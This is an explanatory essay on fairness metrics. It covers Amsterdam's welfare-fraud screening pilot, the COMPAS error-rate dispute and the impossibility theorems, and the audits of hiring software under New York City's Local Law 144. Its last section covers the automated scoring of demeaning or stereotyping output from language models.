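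Reweighting almost equalized the chosen measure, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." But the difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the difference between full-time parents and everyone else. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

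The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with real consequences. The bias had reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

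The city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement over performance is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

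"Inconclusive" may be a fair word for the bias result, given the size of the pilot. If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 80 people, a rate 22% higher among women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would fall to about 4%. A pilot of this size can raise a serious suspicion of bias but is too small to measure it precisely.

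De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

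### Why the measures disagree

Three of the measures are tied together by the base rate, the share $p$ of a group that truly warrants investigation. Let FPR be the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and TPR the true positive rate, meaning the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model flags. Rightly flagged people then make up $p \times TPR$ of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up $(1-p) \times FPR$. Dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives

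$$\frac{FDR}{1-FDR} = \frac{(1-p) \times FPR}{p \times TPR}$$

and rearranging gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \times TPR$$

The Amsterdam figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, and true positive rates of about 44% and 59%. With slightly less rounding, the formula returns the reported false positive rates:

$$\text{Dutch: } 0.887 \times 0.656 \times 0.444 \approx 25.8\%$$

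$$\text{Non-Dutch: } 1.482 \times 0.500 \times 0.592 \approx 43.9\%$$

Suppose that an engineer gives both groups the same false discovery rate, 36%, and the same true positive rate, 50%. With these base rates, the false positive rate must be about 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch ones. No choice of features or training method can change that, because a group's base rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate together determine its false positive rate.

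Researchers worked this out during a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the software's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. This was also roughly true, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

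Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. The base rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula above, ratings that are equally reliable for two such groups must have unequal error rates, unless the software makes no mistakes. Chouldechova also showed that if judges give longer sentences to defendants rated high risk, the average sentence for those who would not have reoffended differs between the groups by the extra sentence length multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Equally reliable ratings can therefore lead to longer sentences for people in one group who would not have reoffended.

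Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that in either group a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of having the predicted property. People who have the property should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it.

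The conflict follows in a few lines. Let $y$ be the average score of people who have the property and $x$ that of people who lack it. If scores are calibrated, the average score over the whole group must equal its base rate:

$$(1-p)x + py = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of $p$ only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means prediction is perfect. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, it applies to human judges and caseworkers as much as to software.

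All these calculations depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the Broward County data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the figures for how reliable a rating was, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests. Chouldechova points out that the police never identify many offenders, so the comparisons may mislead if the police catch offenders in one group more often. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with its subjective label, since a flag counted as "wrong" whenever staff judged it to be wrong.

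### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports concludes from this mathematics that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another. This did happen in Amsterdam. The first model's flags were already right more often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. Removing wrongful flags from the non-Dutch group made its remaining flags even more reliable, so the gap in false discovery rates widened.

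But this does not follow from the theorems, which rule out only equality on all the measures at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If a model starts with large gaps, it may be possible to reduce several of them together. Two hypothetical changes to Amsterdam's first model show this. In the first, better information halves the number of wrongful flags and missed cases in both groups. In the second, the city has no better information and cancels a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random.

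| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Half the errors | A quarter of non-Dutch flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |

Neither change widens any of these gaps. But if the city cancelled flags at random, it would lose a quarter of the non-Dutch cases it had rightly flagged, and it would be openly treating people differently because of their nationality. The gap would also grow from 12 to 15 points on a fifth measure, the share of unflagged people who did warrant investigation. Better prediction has none of these drawbacks, but it needs information that the city may not have had and that applicants may not want it to collect. So trade-offs are common and sometimes severe, but they are certain only for someone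 who wants to close all the gaps completely or nearly so.

### Settling for nearly equal

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate fairness on their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the permitted distance from equal base rates or perfect prediction. The theorem does not establish whether five percentage points is a small tolerance in this sense, which is partly a practical question.

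Using the COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated what it would take to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants while keeping high-risk ratings exactly as reliable in both groups. The software would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. If the reliability of the ratings is allowed to differ by even five points between the groups, many more combinations of error rates become possible.

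In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of positive predictions could all be within five percentage points across groups. They used five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and American census data, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome to predict and a characteristic such as sex or race. In all but three combinations, some selection of people met all three conditions at once. Such a selection usually existed when base rates differed between groups by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

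Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. For long commutes, the base rates of racial groups differed by as much as 20.6 points, but solutions existed for selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. For results in a German examination, rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points, and no solution existed because the overall base rate was only about 11%. Amsterdam's test data, with a 13-point difference around the 50% mark, fall in the range where a solution is more likely.

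These results are less encouraging for an engineer than they look, because Bell and colleagues' program used the true outcomes to choose whom to select. They showed that a nearly fair selection exists, but not that a model can find it from an application form. They say that how to find such models remains an open question.

A tolerance in percentage points can also allow large relative differences when a system selects few people. If a city wrongly flags 2% of one group and 6% of another, the gap is within a five-point tolerance, although the second group is wrongly flagged at three times the rate. Amsterdam's first model would have passed that tolerance on the city's chosen measure, with a gap of 4.0 points between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the city rightly considered it biased. Anyone who sets a tolerance has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio between groups,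 and this is as much a judgement about fairness as the choice of measure.

Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers should keep conflicting metrics even when they cannot satisfy all of them. They say that different metrics express different people's values, so dropping one to remove a contradiction also drops someone's view of fairness. They also think an idea like fairness is too varied for any single formula to capture. Finally, they argue that in practice, a model that has to do well on several competing measures has fewer opportunities to exploit the quirks of one. They cite a medical imaging model whose performance fell by 2% on the hospital's own test data but rose by 5% on data from other hospitals after its developers added a privacy requirement.

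The practical argument is less persuasive than the first two for a case like Amsterdam's, because most of its evidence comes from tasks unlike welfare screening. If the city had set limits in advance for several measures and more groups, it would have had to deal with the growing gaps in false discovery rate and between parents and others before the check went live. Dai and Xiao recommend tolerance ranges that depend on the setting, along with a document for each metric stating whose values the metric reflects and whose it leaves out. They expect critics to say that regulators need one clear standard, and reply that regulators could require an acceptable profile across several measures.

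But someone still has to choose a profile's limits and decide what happens when a model breaks one. A profile also includes only the views that somebody has turned into a formula, which leaves out the strongest objections to Smart Check.

### Faults that better engineering could have fixed

Part of the problem was the training data, not competing ideas of fairness. The data contained far too many cases that warranted investigation, which makes it hard to choose a sensible cut-off. Suppose that only 7% of ordinary applications warranted investigation and that the model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants. It would flag 44% of that 7% and 26% of the remaining 93%, or about 27% of all applicants. Nearly nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. The pilot's real numbers were different, but the calculation shows how a model that seems tolerable on data with many suspicious cases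 can overwhelm investigators when it is used on ordinary applicants.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off in the pilot was too low and the city could easily have raised it. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. The city could also have tested the model on a representative sample, checked its results for parents as well as nationalities, and kept caseworkers screening the same applications during the pilot for comparison. The city needed to establish that its test results would hold for the people the model would actually assess. This is a matter of validity, and none of these changes requires a new theory of fairness.

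The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been, but nobody has established that the caseworkers' decisions caused the model's bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected for this new set of applicants, and some of the change may be due to the small numbers. A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the bias.

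Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equalising results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness for migrant women, and that correcting this would not guarantee fairness for migrant women in particular postcodes. Such biases become harder to detect as the groups get smaller. Bell and colleagues show that dividing people by two characteristics at once generally increases the largest difference in base rates between groups, which leaves fewer models that are even approximately fair.

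### Objections that a fairer model would not have answered

In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, remembered wanting to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In response to the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age from the model. The council was still opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm over all of them was "disproportionate".

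The council was questioning whether the city should screen applicants in this way at all, and no version of false positive share could answer that objection. A model that wrongly flagged every group at the same rate would still have put every applicant through a fraud check. Proportionality depends on how much harm the screening prevents, how much it causes, and whether a less intrusive method would work. Numbers can help with parts of that assessment. The 3% figure is important, although it counts only fraud, and Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Someone still has to decide how much intrusion is worth accepting to find fraud and mistakes.

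De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because he felt the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. But that emotion came from experience with investigations, which the data scientists mostly lacked. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients through the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worried that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls", making errors harder for people to correct. The city's metric did not cover what happens after a wrongful flag. It counted a brief check of bank statements the same as an unannounced home visit. If investigators found that someone had made an innocent paperwork mistake, that could count as a correct flag, whatever the investigation had been like.

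De Zwart objected to predicting citizens' behaviour from data about the past. He acknowledged that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit", including a bias test and a human rights impact assessment, but thought it had applied them to a fundamentally bad idea. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That might take the same skills and much of the same data, and a mistaken flag would do far less harm.

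Elected politicians could have debated these questions, but the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thought the many protocols had obscured questions such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. Choosing false positive share was reasonable, but it was also a decision about how to distribute a burden among residents, and mostly officials and technical staff made it.

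### The biases of the old process

When Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, screening went back to the caseworkers. The city's test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called stopping "a bit like no decision", because the old process had biases too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

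They have a point, because if officials must be able to say for certain that a process does not discriminate, the human process fails too. It also faces the same conflicts between definitions of fairness, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues shows. Without the metric, the city might not have known about the caseworkers' bias. The finding did not surprise Van der Vliet, whose group had always said the existing system was discriminatory, but the test gave officials evidence they had produced themselves.

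The city may still have been right to drop the model. The pilot had increased the number of investigations, and there is little reason to use a model that does no better than the staff it replaces, even if it is no more biased. But the city's decision was weak because it applied its fairness test only to the model and not to the staff. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story.

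## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City wrote a fairness metric into law for employers. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars employers from screening applicants with certain kinds of software unless an independent auditor has recently compared how the software treats men and women and people of different races. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country.

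### What employers have to do

The text of the law, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), applies to software that gives people a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. This includes early screening as well as the final choice. An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

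- An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023 and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule makes the required notice to candidates less useful than it sounds, because they can ask for another selection process but the employer does not have to provide one.

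### The impact ratio

Some tools select people, for example by choosing whom to interview. For these, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

This is the same disparate impact metric on which the scholarship model scored 50%. Unlike the error rates in Amsterdam's welfare check, it requires no judgement about which decisions were correct.

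Other tools only give scores. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants in the sample and uses the share of each group that scored above it:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring group above the median}}$$

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

DCWP designed the calculation to be consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many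 workplace civil rights laws, as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but does not set four fifths, or any other value, as a passing mark. DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action if an audit suggests a disparate impact, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

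The federal government has meanwhile turned against enforcing the law on disparate impact, the idea behind the four-fifths rule. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that this enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The order and memo can change which cases agencies pursue, but they cannot repeal Title VII, which has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. The city's formula does not depend on federal enforcement either, because DCWP's rule spells it out in full. The published ratios may now be more useful to private claimants and state officials than to federal officials.

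### A worked example

Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and a tool chooses whom to interview.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
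| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both well above 0.8, but the whole disadvantage falls on Black women, whose ratio is 0.70. New York is right to require the combined figures, because an auditor who looked only at sex and race separately would have missed this.

When a group is small, a single selection can change the ratios substantially. Suppose that ten Pacific Islanders also apply. Their ratio is 0.60 if the tool selects three of them, 0.80 if it selects four, and 1.00 if it selects five. If it selects six, they become the most selected group, and everyone else's ratio changes too. The ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.85 to 0.71, although the tool's decisions about them are the same.

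The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers. The ten Pacific Islanders make up 2.4%, so the auditor must include their ratio. In DCWP's sample audit, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

The same sample contains a mistake. It lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, and a ratio of 0.97. But the separate rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, for a ratio of about 0.84. A difference of 13 applicants cannot explain a difference of 32 selections. Readers can find this error only because the sample gives the counts behind each ratio, which is a good reason to publish them.

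The version for scores also has a weakness, which is that it can miss gaps among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs, and they recommend measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores.

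### What the ratio leaves out

Even a carefully calculated ratio covers only part of what people mean by fair hiring.

- The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that marks down older people, pregnant women or people with a speech impairment could have perfect ratios. Nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read stopped at the required categories.
- The ratio does not measure whether the tool is any good at finding people who can do the job. Tossing a coin for each applicant would produce ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample. And a low ratio may come from a requirement that the job really has, such as a licence that fewer people in one group hold. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups.
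- People who never applied are missing from every calculation. DCWP says the law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. If such software mostly contacts men, the women it passed over do not count as applicants.
- The ratio covers one tool at one stage, but an applicant may face several tools and then a manager with biases of their own.

Applicants who do not state their race or sex are also left out, and DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

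$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In the worked example, the tool selected 85 of 200 Black applicants. If another 50 applicants had not given their race, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be from 34% to 54%. With the white rate still at 50%, the published ratio would be 0.85, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.68 or as high as 1.08.

In the published audits that gave the number of people with missing information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. This is the worst case for each group, in which everyone with missing information belonged to it and the tool rejected them all. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they instead assumed that these people were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

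### Employers decide whether the law applies

All of this matters only if an employer concludes that the law covers its software. Under DCWP's rule, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

This test can exempt a tool that carries more weight than one it covers. A tool that supplies 34% of an applicant's total score is covered if two interviews supply 33% each, but a tool that supplies 50% is not covered if a single interview supplies the other half, unless the employer uses the tool to overrule the interviewer. Many employers do not set explicit weights. A recruiter might get 2,000 applications in an order set by software, read the first 50 and choose from those. The software's ordering determined which applications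 were read, but the employer can argue that the recruiter's reading counted for more.

While the rule was still a draft, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition was too narrow. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of the public comments that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition. In slides for a 2023 meeting with auditors, DCWP advised employers to consult experts about whether their tools are covered. An employer that decides its tool is not covered publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

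This discretion makes the published ratios hard to interpret as a group. An employer that expects an embarrassing result has an incentive to decide that its tool falls outside the law, or to change the weights until it does. Nobody knows how many employers have done this. Even if every published ratio were accurate, together they would probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

### What employers published

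For an early study, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Wright et al. call this situation "null compliance". Gerchick and colleagues report that the study's 13 distinct audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8.

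Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, but none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

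That 53% is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a complete audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Even if only 4% of ratios are low, many audits will contain at least one. This is another reason to be careful about treating a single low ratio as proof of discrimination.

The quality of the audits varied widely. The rule lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which the formula does not allow, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups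 could serve as the comparison. Some auditors understandably avoided using very small groups, since a handful of applicants can easily become the most selected group.

Employers can also rely on audits that pool data from several companies. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records, but these may be a tiny part of the total, and the other companies may hire for very different jobs. Some employers using the same vendor's tools reported identical results. An applicant cannot tell from such a report how the tool treats people at that particular company.

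The law also lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose doing so, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. It doesn't specify how auditors should interpret the evidence. The city set no threshold for passing, but some auditors and vendors announced passes. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic information was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

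### Weak enforcement and the city's response

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in a December 2025 review that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. They also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where DCWP had found only one problem.

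*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received very few. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants whose employer never told them about the software have no reason to complain about it. DCWP also lacked technical expertise and made little use of the city technology office that had agreed to provide it. These failures have little to do with the impact ratio itself. The city was not reliably checking even the law's simplest duties, which are to publish a document and give notice.

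DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn of 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes give DCWP a better chance of finding missing audits and notices, but they do not narrow employers' discretion over which tools are covered, because that discretion comes from the rule.

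### What refrigerators have that hiring lacks

One could conclude that the city needs a stricter numeric limit. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) makes a general case for numeric tests of AI systems, using refrigerators as an example. US law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. A manufacturer knows the limit before designing the product, and an inspector can test a finished refrigerator without knowing how the manufacturer built it. Such tests would be useful for AI because companies often buy models whose development they cannot examine. Standard metrics would also let them compare models.

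Piorkowski and colleagues do not want to rely on numbers alone. They compare a good assessment to a medical check-up, in which the doctor asks how the patient feels and also orders blood tests. They also note that the energy limits are part of a system of labels, test procedures and safety standards that took decades to develop.

Two proposed criteria for a good metric are that a difference in score should reflect a meaningful difference in risk, and that improving the system should improve the score. The impact ratio can fail both criteria when groups are small. In the worked example, one more interview for a Pacific Islander made the tool look worse for Black applicants.

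Hiring lacks several things that make the refrigerator limit work. Legislators could supply some of them:

- There is a limit. New York requires a measurement but sets no passing value.
- A manufacturer cannot avoid the test by deciding that its refrigerator is not really a refrigerator.
- The manufacturer is responsible for meeting the limit. New York makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor usually knows more about the software.

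A refrigerator's energy use is very close to what the regulator wants to know, whereas equal selection rates are only a disputed proxy for fairness in hiring. Two refrigerators of the same model should also use about the same amount of energy under the same test conditions. A hiring tool's impact ratio can vary with the employer, job, cut-off and group of applicants, so one test cannot show how the tool will perform everywhere.

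Making 0.8 the legal limit would therefore be a mistake. A tool that passed 96% of men and 80% of women would meet the limit with a ratio of 0.83, while rejecting women five times as often as men. A hard limit would also give employers and auditors more reason to choose favourable data. Using 0.8 as a trigger for review, with a minimum group size, would make more sense. An employer below it would have to show that the tool measures something the job requires and that no fairer method would work as well. This would keep the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and attach a consequence to the published number.

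Gerchick and colleagues would start with more basic changes. They want employers to register an audit in a standard format with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and they want the agency to keep every audit in one public place. These changes would make compliance easier to check, much as standard tests and labels do for refrigerators, without requiring agreement on what fairness is.

Other states have so far taken different routes. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or other protected characteristics. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires detailed notices instead of bias audits. Employers there can choose to test their tools, and courts may consider the tests as evidence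 if someone sues.

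## Scoring demeaning and stereotyping text from language models

Before anyone can count the demeaning sentences in a chatbot's output, someone has to decide which sentences are demeaning, and the words alone are often not enough to tell. A hiring audit doesn't start with this kind of judgment, because anyone can check whether a tool moved an applicant forward.

A teenager might say "My neighbour is queer" to mock the neighbour, and a friend might say it because queer is the neighbour's own word for himself. A court reporter might quote it from a witness statement, and a history teacher might use it to explain how an insult became a name that many people chose for themselves. A scoring rule that takes only the sentence as input must give all four uses the same score, so at any threshold it will flag either all of them or none. A more sophisticated rule would not help, because the sentence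 does not contain the information needed to tell the uses apart.

### What representational harm is

A system causes representational harm when its output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) analyse this harm using the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by speaking, which separates an utterance's words from its purpose and its effects. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about an ability, but the purpose is to request the salt, and one effect is that somebody passes it.

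Corvi and colleagues place representational harm among the effects. In their account, a system's output does harm when it helps entrench a social hierarchy that gives some groups less power, status or opportunity than others. They describe three kinds of act that have this effect:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and makes some trait a mark of really belonging to it, as in "Gay men are not very masculine." Praise can stereotype people too.
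- Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making any trait a test of membership. Their example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
- Erasure ignores a difference that matters socially, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

Erasure is especially hard to score because the problem is often something missing. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lists only men when a user asks for talented soccer players. Each name on the list is harmless on its own, but the list leaves out women.

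Anyone who scores text sees the words but has to infer their purpose and cannot see their effects. Corvi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining the hierarchy as further entrenched as soon as the system produces the text. That makes the harm easier to count, but one could object that a sentence nobody reads does not change anyone's standing.

### From a harm definition to a defect rate

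Microsoft researchers published an early method for doing this scoring automatically. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, describe a procedure in which language models do most of the work:

1. Experts on a particular harm define it, write guidelines with examples for recognising it, and decide what counts as a defect. On a scale of violent content from 1 to 10, for instance, a defect might be anything that scores 7 or more.
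2. The experts also write persona templates, which are instructions for a simulated user with blanks for details such as names and topics. In one template, the user tells a chatbot that they have read about some topic and asks for more information.
3. A language model plays this user and holds a conversation with the system under test.
4. Another model reads the conversation, applies the experts' guidelines, and writes down a score and its reasons.
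5. Software calculates the defect rate, which is the share of tested outputs that the procedure marks as harmful:

$$\text{defect rate} = \frac{\text{conversations with a severity score of 7 or more}}{\text{all conversations tested}}$$

The scoring model takes the whole conversation as input, which provides some of the context that a lone sentence lacks, such as a user's request for help with a history lesson. Its input still does not establish who will read the result or what they will do with it.

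In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 played the users in conversations with three unnamed models and scored the models' responses. Their defect rates for hateful or unfair content were 14.9%, 14.4% and 13.2%. These differences may be mostly chance. If each model had held 1,000 separate conversations, two equally good models would differ by at least 1.7 percentage points more than a quarter of the time. Other differences were too large to dismiss as chance. One model reproduced copyrighted songs in 45.8% of the relevant tests, and the other two did so in 17.9%.

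Magooda and colleagues warn against taking a defect rate of 0% as proof that a system is harmless. A 0% rate means only that the system did not appear to fail any test in the current set. Even for conversations like the simulated ones, zero defects in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 defects per million conversations. Real users may also behave differently from simulated ones. Magooda and colleagues add that a simulated user may not write the way people in some groups do, so the test could miss harms to those groups.

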